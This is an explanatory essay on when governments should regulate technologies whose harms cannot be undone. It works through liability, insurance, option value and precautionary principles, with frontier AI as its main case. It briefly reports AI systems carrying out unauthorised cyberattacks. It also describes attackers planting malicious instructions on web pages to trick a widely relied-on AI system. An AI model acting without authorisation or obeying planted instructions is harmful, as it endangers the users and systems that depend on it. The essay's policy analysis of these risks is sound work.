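# When a few firms put many people at risk: the case for regulating technologies whose harms cannot be undone

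## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to hold?

A government can try to reduce accidents through liability, which makes whoever is responsible pay after someone is hurt, or through prior regulation, which imposes binding rules beforehand, such as tests, licences and audits. Most countries use both for most dangerous things. For example, a motorist needs a licence before driving and may be sued after a crash.

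The balance between the two is hardest to strike for technologies that can cause irreversible harm, are controlled by high-leverage actors, or both. Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo at any acceptable cost. High-leverage actors (a working label, not a legal term) are firms or public bodies that can, with a single decision, change the risk to a very large number of people who took no part in the decision. The operator of a nuclear reactor is one example.

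The argument for regulating such technologies before they do harm has five premises:

1. The technology could plausibly do serious harm.
2. Nobody could undo that harm or properly compensate for it.
3. The people who decide how much risk to run bear only a small part of the harm.
4. Lawsuits, insurance and self-restraint leave much of that gap open.
5. A regulator would do better than no regulator.

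If all five conditions hold, the government should impose binding rules before the harm occurs. None of them mentions AI, and many people accept some and doubt others. For example, *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Irish Times, calls AI definitely dangerous and argues that governments should regulate it, but predicts that the attempt will fail.

### Why people press the argument now about AI

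Frontier AI fits the description unusually well. A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted only five to ten such firms in the United States. There are so few because a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. Training one takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called its training compute and counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Yet one of these firms, OpenAI, says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Those people chose to depend on one company's system, but the number its mistakes could hurt without having any say may be larger. In 2026 AI systems also carried out cyberattacks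 that nobody had authorised. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report, reports that six technology chiefs signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, and that 64 per cent of Americans in a poll that month thought AI was developing too fast. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let a new federal regulator block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

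### Is serious harm plausible, and would it be irreversible?

The best evidence so far comes from computer security. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) cites Claude Mythos Preview, a model built by Amodei's own company, Anthropic, as proof that the strongest systems now endanger banks and critical infrastructure. Amodei believes that biological risks may soon follow. He has a stake in regulation because it would bind Anthropic, but it is hard to say whether that stake inclines him for or against it, since rules would cost Anthropic money but might cost smaller rivals more.

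Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, are less convinced. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they agree that people will misuse AI. But they point out that freely available tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that these became core tools of defence. They add that a biological attack still takes materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. In the comments on Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, someone replying to a "Congressman Beyer" doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, partly because researchers have made more progress than many expected on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), but accepts that a bioweapon designed by AI is a plausible exception.

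The premise holds despite these objections because it requires only that serious harm be plausible. Someone who thinks human extinction is a fantasy can still accept the premise. It is harder to say how plausible the harm must be. That depends partly on what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

For the argument to hold, "irreversible" must mean harm so large, or of such a kind, that no payment could put the people affected back anywhere near where they were. If one death were enough, the premise would also cover ladders and swimming pools, since every death is irreversible for the person who dies. European legislators already use the word in something like this sense. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that a "serious incident" under the Act includes a "serious and irreversible disruption"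 of critical infrastructure. A single death also counts, with no test of reversibility, presumably because death is always irreversible.

A decision can be irreversible before it causes any harm. For example, some developers publish their models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then run or alter these open-weight models, and no one can recall them. A developer that keeps the parameters on its own computers can at least switch the model off.

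In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. If each generation arrives before people have understood the last one, they have less chance to notice a mistake while they can still correct it. Hashim and colleagues describe the draft SAFE AI Act, one of the three bills, as the first to address this risk directly.

### Who bears the cost?

An external cost is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. An invented example shows how it distorts the decision. Suppose a firm will earn $2 billion by releasing a product that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The firm would bear $20 billion of that damage, through lost customers and a lower share price. The other $480 billion is external.

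The expected value of the release is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. For the firm this is 2 − (0.01 × 20) = $1.8 billion, so it goes ahead. For everyone taken together it is 2 − (0.01 × 500) = −$3 billion, an expected loss. The firm gains on average as long as the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent (2 ÷ 20), but society gains only if it is below 0.4 per cent (2 ÷ 500). If the chance is between those two figures, a rational firm will go ahead even though the release leaves the world worse off on average.

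Benefits also reach people outside the firm, and this can reverse the answer. If customers get $4 billion of value beyond what they pay, the total becomes $6 billion − $5 billion = $1 billion, and blocking the release is a mistake. An external cost therefore makes the firm's willingness to proceed poor evidence that proceeding is wise, but it doesn't justify a ban by itself.

The head of an AI company has good reason to be careful, because he would die in a worldwide catastrophe along with everyone else. But he would be weighing his own life and his family's against his prospects of wealth and fame, while several billion other people would have their lives at stake without those prospects.

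### Could lawsuits, insurance or restraint close the gap?

In principle, liability alone could deter the firm. If the firm in the example knew it would have to pay for all $500 billion of harm, its own expected value would also be −$3 billion, and it would hold back without regulation.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that whether liability works in practice depends on four things: how much the firm knows about the risk compared with the authorities, whether it could pay for the full harm, whether anyone would actually sue it, and what each system costs to run. A firm usually knows its own technology best, which favours liability. Liability also costs less to run, because courts act only after something has gone wrong. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a firm much less when the harm would exceed everything it owns, or when victims could never trace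 the harm to its source. Large-scale irreversible harm would, almost by definition, exceed what the firm could pay.

Insurers might give firms some of the missing incentive to be careful by charging careless firms more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that this has real potential for frontier AI because the industry's incentives are so badly distorted. Firms are racing for market share, and no single firm has enough reason to prevent an accident that would damage the reputation of all. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did that kind of damage to the nuclear power industry. The paper also concludes that insurers would probably do little about damage too large for the biggest developers to pay for, and that the law may have to require firms to buy cover. If so, insurance is a weaker alternative to prior regulation, because a duty to insure is itself a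 binding rule that applies before harm occurs.

On self-restraint, another commenter on Hyperdimensional argues that AI companies known for safety should be able to raise money and buy insurance more cheaply, and that this incentive improves their conduct more efficiently than a statute could. That may well be true of accidents that lenders and insurers can price. But they have no record from which to price a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, and a firm that slows down voluntarily may lose customers to one that doesn't.

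### Would a regulator do better?

Regulators also make mistakes. Amodei wants frontier models to pass tests and audits before release, much as aircraft do, but concedes that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs and that their rules can end up both burdensome and ineffective. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) treats both regulation and liability as imperfect. In this model, regulation misses the right level of care because the regulator knows too little, while liability misses it because firms may escape suit or be unable to pay. Either can turn out better than the other, and using both is generally better than relying on one. A useful comparison of courts and regulators must therefore account for the flaws of both.

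"No regulator" is a misleading baseline because governments have other options. Kapoor and Narayanan want them to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand an attack, whoever launches it. Their proposals include better screening of synthetic biology orders and paying experts to find security flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. They hold that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm. They also think restricting releases would achieve little, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, and a ban that delays the risk by a few months still deprives the public of useful tools.

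They admit that the US federal government has not been good at resilience either, which weakens their position. Still, they set the right test. A defender of prior regulation has to show that it would work better than a serious resilience programme, or add something to it, and not just that it would be better than doing nothing.

### Is one feature enough, or does it take both?

There are two versions of this argument, and people often switch between them. In the broad version, the government should regulate in advance if the harm would be irreversible or if a few high-leverage actors control the risk. In the narrow version, it should do so only if both are true. The grid below illustrates where the two versions differ, though in real cases both conditions are matters of degree.

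| | Irreversible harm | Reversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Few actors decide** | Reactor accident | Payment network outage |
| **Many actors decide** | Antibiotic resistance | Poor restaurant hygiene |

A few operators run nuclear reactors, and a bad accident can leave land unusable for decades. A payment network is also run by a few people, and its failure may stop millions of purchases in an afternoon, but the service comes back and the company can refund its customers. Antibiotic resistance, by contrast, involves millions of doctors, patients and farmers who each add a little to the spread of resistant bacteria, and nobody has a dependable way to restore a drug that has stopped working. Restaurant meals are also prepared by many cooks, but most people who get an upset stomach from one recover.

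Of the examples, the narrow version of the argument covers only the reactor, while the broad version covers all but the restaurant. Yet governments regulate restaurants too, and hardly anyone objects. Diners cannot see into the kitchen, and people who fall ill can seldom prove which meal caused it, so the threat of a lawsuit does not keep kitchens clean. These are ordinary reasons to regulate in advance, and they do not depend on irreversibility or leverage.

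Irreversibility and leverage are reasons for rules to be stricter and to come earlier. An inspector who misses a filthy kitchen can close it next month, and health departments learn from each outbreak. When a harm is irreversible, the lesson may come too late to be of use. Leverage increases the number of people affected by one bad decision. It also makes the regulator's work easier, since ten companies are simpler to watch than a hundred thousand kitchens.

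If one feature is missing, the argument depends more heavily on another premise. If the harm is reversible, as with the payment network, a solvent firm can compensate its customers, so the case for prior rules depends on showing that lawsuits would still fall short. If there are many actors, as with antibiotics, the case depends on whether a regulator can change what millions of people do at a tolerable cost. The narrow version is easier to defend because it avoids the worst of both difficulties, but it justifies much less.

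Frontier AI belongs in more than one box of the grid, because the grid sorts harms and a single technology can cause several kinds. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine attackers planting malicious instructions on web pages to trick an AI system that hundreds of millions of people and organisations rely on. Systems across the economy could fail at once, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. Much of that damage would resemble a very bad payment outage. A pathogen designed with a frontier model belongs in the same box as the reactor, but only while a few firms control the models that can design it. If equally capable open-weight models spread, the same harm moves down the grid towards antibiotic resistance. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules aimed at large developers might then be inadequate, but think they would still be necessary. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about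 the gap between closed and open models, each new capability stays in the reactor's box for a few months at most.

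## Why does an irreversible harm justify acting before it is proven?

Proof that a technology is dangerous often comes only from using it, and if the damage is irreversible, the proof comes too late. This common-sense argument for acting early doesn't settle how much to give up for the sake of caution. Economists worked out an answer in the 1970s, starting with the case of forests.

### The value of keeping a choice open

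Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined an official deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers. The official doesn't yet know how much people will value the forest in future, but expects to know more later. They showed that the official should give extra weight to preserving the forest for now, because loggers could still cut it down next year, while nobody could restore an ancient forest once it was cut. Henry (1974) developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

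The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the extra value is zero unless the future is uncertain, one of the choices is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more before choosing.

Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value. It is the value of waiting when the decision-maker will learn something, minus the value of waiting when he won't. In symbols, where E means the expected value:

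Quasi-option value = E[max(go ahead, hold back)] − max(E[go ahead], E[hold back])

In the first term, the decision-maker learns the truth before choosing the better action, while in the second he must choose based on averages. The first term can never be smaller, because someone who has learned the truth can still act as if he hadn't. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the formal proof.

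### A worked example

Suppose a firm has a new product that may not be safe. The figures below are gains and losses to society as a whole, in billions of dollars, so they include harm the firm would never pay for. They ignore discounting, the usual practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones.

Deploying the product now yields 10 in the first period. There is an 80 per cent chance that the product is safe, in which case deploying it yields another 40 in the second period. If the product is harmful, it causes a permanent loss of 150.

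| Strategy | If safe (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 − 150 = −140 | 12 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then choose | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 40 | −150 | 2 |
| Deploy now, withdraw at once on bad news | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 | 42 |

Immediate deployment is worth 12, but waiting and learning is worth 32, so approving immediate deployment would be a mistake. A simple cost-benefit analysis would lead to approval because 12 is more than zero.

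Deploying now is worse than waiting because it is irreversible. If the firm could withdraw the product before it did any damage, deploying now would be worth 42 and would be better than waiting.

Learning matters just as much. If a government delays the product for a year and learns nothing, it loses 10 and faces the same gamble as before, which is the worst result in the table. A moratorium without a research programme is therefore hard to defend on these grounds.

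The quasi-option value here is 32 − 2 = 30, which is also the most that anyone should give up to wait. The first-period benefit is only 10, so waiting is better by 20. If that benefit were more than 30, society would do better to deploy at once and accept a one-in-five chance of disaster. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly because another economist had confused quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of waiting, which can be. Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that irreversible projects should always be delayed.

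### How likely must the harm be?

The same numbers show how much evidence a regulator needs. Whether the firm deploys now or waits, society gets the 40 if the product is safe, so that part cancels out. Deploying now adds a certain 10 and a chance of losing 150. Waiting is better whenever

chance of harm × 150 > 10

which means whenever the chance is above 10/150, or about 6.7 per cent. Immediate deployment still has a positive expected value until the chance reaches about 26 per cent. Between those two figures, an analyst who looks only at averages will approve a product that ought to wait.

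Delay is justified when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of delay divided by the size of the harm. The threshold therefore falls as the possible harm grows, and if the possible loss were 1,500 instead of 150, a chance of 0.7 per cent would be enough. A regulator can reasonably act long before the harm is proven, because it is enough to know that the chance of harm is probably above the threshold. Someone who wants a delay also has to say something about what it will cost.

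The example assumes that waiting reveals the whole truth, but real tests rarely reveal everything. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the harmful products. Waiting is then worth 32 − 15 = 17, still more than the 12 without waiting. The test must catch at least a third of harmful products to be worth the delay. Tests also cost money, and in the original example society should pay no more than 20 for a perfect one.

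A harder problem is that some information comes only from going ahead with the risky activity. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and they agree that it strengthens the case for doing at least some of the activity. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. But they think most environmental questions don't require this. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down.

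AI falls somewhere in between. A developer can test privately whether a model can find flaws in software, but can't easily discover in a laboratory how a hundred million people will come to depend on the model. A limited release may provide that information, as long as the harm stays limited too. How quickly to expand such a release is a separate mathematical problem.

The original result is most secure when the choice is all or nothing, as with a single tract of land. When people can choose how much to invest, economists have found cases in which irreversibility doesn't favour holding back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that irreversibility favours holding back more often than most economists recognise, but finds that this isn't so if people are very unwilling to accept lower living standards in one period for higher ones in another.

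### Precautionary principles

Lawyers and diplomats usually express the idea as a precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up the much stronger Wingspread statement in 1998. It calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, reversible or not, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

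The worked example supports something close to the Rio version. It gives a reason to act under uncertainty when the damage is irreversible, and it still counts the cost of acting. It does not support a general duty to prove that everything new is safe.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein tries to make the precautionary principle more precise by splitting it. One part is an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm, and don't know how large or likely it is, should give something up now, not necessarily money, to keep the option of preventing the harm later. In the worked example, society gives up 10 by waiting.

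Keeping future choices open sometimes requires acting now. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so preserving choices about the climate means cutting emissions now. With a new technology, the firm usually has to hold back, and the government acts by requiring it to do so.

Sunstein's other proposal, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, calls for special precautions against the worst case when that case is extremely bad. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And nobody can assign probabilities to some dangers, so nobody can calculate their expected value.

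That last difficulty applies to any technology without a track record. One response is to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but this can give silly results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that pays either 7 or 6 with one that pays either 15 or 5. Following maximin means choosing the first, giving up a possible 15 to get 6 instead of 5 in the worst case.

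The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, only when four conditions hold: nobody can confidently estimate the probabilities, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. Many disputes about frontier AI are about the second condition. For example, someone who expects AI to cure cancer cares a great deal about gains above the minimum.

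In the worked example, maximin also ranks waiting and abandoning the product for good equally, because the worst result of each is zero. Another rule, minimax regret, uses no probabilities either, and picks the choice that could fall least far short of the best choice in hindsight. Deploying now could fall short by 140, abandoning the product by 50, and waiting by 10, so waiting is the best choice under this rule.

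### Two meanings of "irreversible"

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that people may call a harm irreversible either because it takes away choices, a loss that quasi-option value measures, or because it destroys something unique that nothing else can make up for. When a species of tiger dies out, the loss is more than the money people would have paid to keep the option of seeing one.

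This second meaning doesn't make the tiger infinitely valuable. People often trade unique things against ordinary ones, and parents take some precautions for their children but not others. Sunstein argues that people who treated such a loss as a sum of money would misunderstand what they had lost. He concedes that this gives regulators no formula. But it does cast doubt on the worked example, which uses a single figure of 150 for whatever the harm destroys. If the harm is the end of a species, or of a people, the arithmetic may still be the best guide, but the number is a judgement, and two careful analysts could differ over it by a factor of a hundred.

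A harm can be irreversible because it removes an option or because it destroys something people value for its own sake, and either can happen without the other. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) applies this distinction to the overuse of antibiotics, among other cases. When bacteria become resistant to a drug, doctors lose an option they would like to have back, but people don't value the drug for its own sake.

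### What exactly is permanent?

The step that cannot be undone is often a different event from the harm itself, so it helps to identify that step for any technology. Three cases show how much it can vary.

| Case | What nobody can undo | What people could still do | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model weights | Strangers have copies | Strengthen defences against misuse | Useful tools and research |
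| Gene drive in the wild | The wild population's genes have changed | Release a second drive, with changes of its own | Lives, if the drive would have stopped a disease |
| Mirror-image bacteria | A self-sustaining organism is loose | Perhaps protect some people and crops | Probably little |

A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) always loses flexibility, because it cannot undo the publication, but only some uses of the model lead to an irreplaceable loss. If the model helps criminals break into computers, the owners can often restore the systems, but if it helps someone spread a lethal pathogen, the deaths cannot be undone.

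A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them next year. But withholding them may make a difference for only a few months, if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about how soon open-weight models catch up. The value of that delay depends on how people use it, for example to fix software flaws found using the model.

A gene drive is a genetic change that most of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Scientists have built gene drives in laboratory mosquitoes, hoping to suppress malaria. Once the mosquitoes were released, nobody could recapture them all. A second drive might overwrite the first, but it would leave engineered genes of its own, so the population would not return to its earlier state.

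A gene drive that permanently changes wild mosquitoes may not be harmful. If it got rid of malaria and did nothing else, most people would be delighted that it was permanent. The worry is that it could affect other species, and scientists can learn only part of what they need to know from mosquitoes in cages. Some drives are meant to die out after a number of generations, which makes releasing them more like a trial.

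No one has yet reported creating a mirror-image bacterium. Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Cells build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in their DNA are right-handed. A mirror-image bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by molecular shape, and many viruses that infect bacteria recognise their hosts the same way, so a mirror-image bacterium might escape much of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. If it could also feed itself outdoors, it could spread and evolve, and no one would have a way to remove it from soil or seawater. That would be irreversible in both of Sunstein's senses. Publishing a method for making one would be an earlier irreversible step, because the knowledge could not be taken back.

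It would be odd to apply the same rule to the last two cases just because both are irreversible, since the harm from delay also has to be weighed against the harm the technology could do. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them young African children, so each year without an effective gene drive could mean many more deaths. Delaying mirror-image bacteria looks much less harmful, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without making a cell that reproduces. Even a slight chance of disaster is therefore enough to justify holding back on the bacteria.

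### Isn't every loss irreversible?

Sunstein writes that people who worry about irreversible harm mean large changes for the worse that last a very long time. He gives this definition in response to a fair objection, which he raises himself, that the word "irreversible" covers everything. Time runs in one direction, so an afternoon spent playing tennis can never be spent working. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but no one proposes a special principle for a harm that small.

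That answer depends largely on how serious the harm is, and it leaves no sharp line between reversible and irreversible. The worked example doesn't need one. Suppose the firm could withdraw a harmful product and repair some share of the damage. Deploying now is better than waiting only if that share exceeds two-thirds, so waiting can be better even when much of the damage is reversible. The useful question for a regulator is how much of the harm people could undo, and at what cost.

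American courts already make judgements like this when they decide whether to issue a preliminary injunction, an order that freezes the situation before a trial if one side would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Some courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in 1987 and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides, though it added that money can seldom make up for environmental injury and that the balance will usually favour protection when such injury is likely. Sunstein describes an exception that the lower courts had already allowed. If closing a logging road would stop foresters from removing diseased trees and let the disease spread through the forest, the judge should leave the road open.

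### What about the people who die waiting?

Delaying a technology can also cause deaths, which are irreversible too. The standard example is drug lag, in which a regulator trying to protect patients from badly tested medicines keeps a good one from them for years. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping options open may fall on the people least able to bear it, and notes that poor countries stand to gain most from genetically modified crops.

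This objection is right about the moral facts, and any calculation has to include them. In the worked example, they count toward the first-period benefit. If that benefit is measured in lives saved and totals more than 30, the firm should deploy at once. The objection is therefore sometimes decisive, as it clearly is for some medicines.

The harm done by delay does not automatically outweigh the case for waiting, because most delays postpone a benefit without destroying it. People who die in the meantime never receive the benefit, but later people still do. After a permanent catastrophe, there may be no later benefit at all. Some opportunities do disappear, however. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a delay can make anything like the original action impossible later. In the worked example, waiting becomes the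 wrong choice only if the later benefit shrinks from 40 to below 15.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein (2002) argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it rules out every course of action, including doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power avoids reactor accidents but may lead a country to burn more coal. Rules that keep out genetically modified food may also keep out cheaper and healthier food.

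A rule's cost can endanger people by making them poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein gives the example of a proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water that would have cost over $200 million a year. It might have saved more than 100 lives a year, or as few as six. Some researchers estimate that one person dies for every $7 million that regulation takes out of the economy, which would mean nearly 30 deaths a year from the rule. Others put the figure at $50 million, which would mean four. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these estimates. But if the lowest estimate of lives saved and the highest estimate of deaths are right, a rule meant as a precaution might kill more people than it saved.

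Sunstein's argument is very damaging to the Wingspread statement but much less so to the weaker versions, which he calls unobjectionable. A regulator who compares the dangers on each side can still reach a decision. In the worked example, both courses have drawbacks, but one is plainly better. The philosopher David Resnik asks only for reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious, and he counts cost-effectiveness as part of being reasonable. This standard avoids paralysis, but nearly all the difficulty lies in deciding what is reasonable. Whether any precautionary principle can serve as a strict decision rule is still in dispute. The philosopher Martin Peterson argues that such a rule conflicts with other well-established requirements of rational choice, while *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* rejects some of his premises.

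Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued instead in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mostly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. If people may not try anything until they have shown it to be safe, they lose the knowledge and wealth that would have protected them. He preferred to prepare for unpredictable dangers by building a general ability to recover. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar case for resilience.

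Wildavsky was probably right about trial and error for most technologies. Early aircraft and early surgery killed many people, and later ones are safer because of what engineers and surgeons learned. But trial and error works only if someone survives each error and can correct it. Wildavsky's argument also assumes that people have to try a thing to learn about it, which Fisher and Hanemann treat as a factual question to settle case by case. The argument is much weaker when a laboratory can supply the information first. Trial and error is a bad way to learn when no laboratory can do so and a small trial might cause all the damage.

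### Can't rules and investments be permanent too?

The theory of option value applies to business investment as well as land preservation. Pindyck (1990) explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most business investment is largely irreversible, because a firm that builds a factory can't get its money back by changing its mind. Fisher shows that a firm deciding when to build and an official deciding whether to preserve land face formally the same mathematical problem. A rule that requires expensive equipment can therefore be an irreversible choice too. Fisher has written elsewhere that it is unclear in the abstract whether uncertainty is a reason to spend sooner or later on climate change. Sunstein concludes that regulators usually face irreversible losses on more than one side and have to compare the size and likelihood of those losses.

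Precaution against a catastrophe is often the better choice, because society can absorb the loss of a firm's wasted capital. But flexible rules have a drawback that their advocates tend to overlook. Pindyck finds that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk. A regulator who may change the rules next year creates the kind of risk that makes firms put off building, including things that would make the technology safer.

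A temporary ban may also become permanent because the officials who run it, or the companies it shelters from competition, want to keep it. In the worked example, waiting remains the better choice unless there is more than a 62.5 per cent chance that the government never lifts the ban, even after tests show the product to be safe. That threshold is high, but it falls quickly if the product is more likely to be safe than the example assumes.

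Products also become entrenched. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, made this point about the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American agencies to study environmental effects before they approve a project. He argued that officials are reluctant to tear down what they have already built, so a study done after construction begins may change nothing. Once hospitals and banks have reorganised their work around an AI system, few governments would willingly impose the disruption of switching it off, even if the developer still could.

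A legislature can at least write an expiry date into a ban, so that it lapses unless members vote to renew it on the evidence they then have. But sometimes people want a rule that is hard to reverse. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. A government that expects heavy lobbying, or expects to be tempted by the profits of a dangerous technology, may have a similar reason to make its rules hard to undo. It would give up some of the flexibility that justified waiting, so it should be confident that its future judgement will be worse than its present one.

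## How fast should a dangerous technology grow while people are still learning about it?

Most technologies reach people gradually, so a government rarely has to choose between a full release and none. It can let a product grow from a few users to many and watch what happens. But the more people use the product, the harder it becomes to change course.

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change it easily but don't know what harms to prevent. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. People now call this the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the worst thing about motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Whole towns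 depended on the car by the time people worried about exhaust fumes.

The economist Joshua Gans finds the same problem in research, although the paper, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), is mainly about how quickly people should take up AI. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where military needs drove early design choices that might otherwise have favoured safety and efficiency. By the time a design's harms come to light, the design may be so far ahead that nobody can easily switch to a safer one. Gans therefore recommends that governments fund alternative designs early, even if one already dominates the market.

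A slower rollout gives people more time to learn about a technology while it is still easy to change course. How much the extra time helps depends on how they learn.

### Learning by use and learning by waiting

Suppose a firm wants to offer a product to a billion people, and the product will seriously harm 1 in 100,000 of them. If the firm releases it to everyone at once, it will harm about 10,000 people. If the firm starts with 10 million people, or 1 per cent, it will harm about 100. A hundred cases are usually enough to reveal the problem, so starting small spares about 9,900 people.

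A much smaller trial, with 300,000 people, would give the firm a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, but one case proves little if people also get the same illness for other reasons. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people would have fallen ill anyway. Among 300,000 people, doctors would expect 33 cases instead of 30, and nobody would notice the difference. Among 10 million, they would expect 1,100 instead of 1,000, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand trials.

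Even the larger trial can miss some harms. If the harm takes five years to appear and the firm expands after one, everyone may have used the product before the first person falls ill. Other harms appear only at full scale. A program that prompts all investors to sell at the same moment could cause a crash, even if a trial with 1 per cent of them barely moved the market. A trial also limits the damage only if the damage stays among the participants. If one of the 10 million uses the product to make a pathogen, it could infect people outside the trial.

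Economists distinguish between learning about a technology by expanding its use and learning by waiting while researchers study what already exists. Expanding use risks spreading something dangerous that people can't withdraw, while waiting delays the benefits. The main economic models of how fast to adopt AI differ largely because they make different assumptions about which kind of learning matters.

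### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which people can learn whether a new technology is dangerous only by waiting. Each industry can keep the old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, some of the industries that switched can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become by then.

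Nobody knows at the start whether a technology will cause a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's illustration, the chance starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40. The best policy is to allow the technology first in the industries where it could do the least damage, then in others as confidence grows.

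If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should usually spread more slowly. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Another is that fast growth puts most of the benefits in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them.

The faster a technology improves, the more heavily permanent damage can weigh against adopting it early. If a yearly sum grows for ever at rate *g*, and people discount the future at rate *r*, its total value is 1/(*r* − *g*) times its value in the first year. Acemoglu and Lensman set *r* at 4 per cent. If the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, permanent damage counts for 1/0.014, or about 71 times its first-year value. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, the damage counts for 1/0.002, or 500 times. Adopting a year earlier adds only one year of benefits. In their illustration, full adoption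 takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

These figures are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their conclusions. The higher growth rate is just below the discount rate, where small changes have enormous effects. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the damage is between one and five times what an industry produces (when the two technologies start out equally good), and that half the industries that switched can't switch back. When the damage in an industry is smaller than its output with the new technology, the result reverses, and faster progress calls for faster adoption.

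Without regulation, firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation written by AI might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so an industry that should wait could be among the first to adopt. A uniform tax wouldn't fix the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough.

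### What changes if people learn by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about a technology at the same rate however many industries have adopted it. They defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans calls such learning "lab learning" and asks what happens if people can learn only through use.

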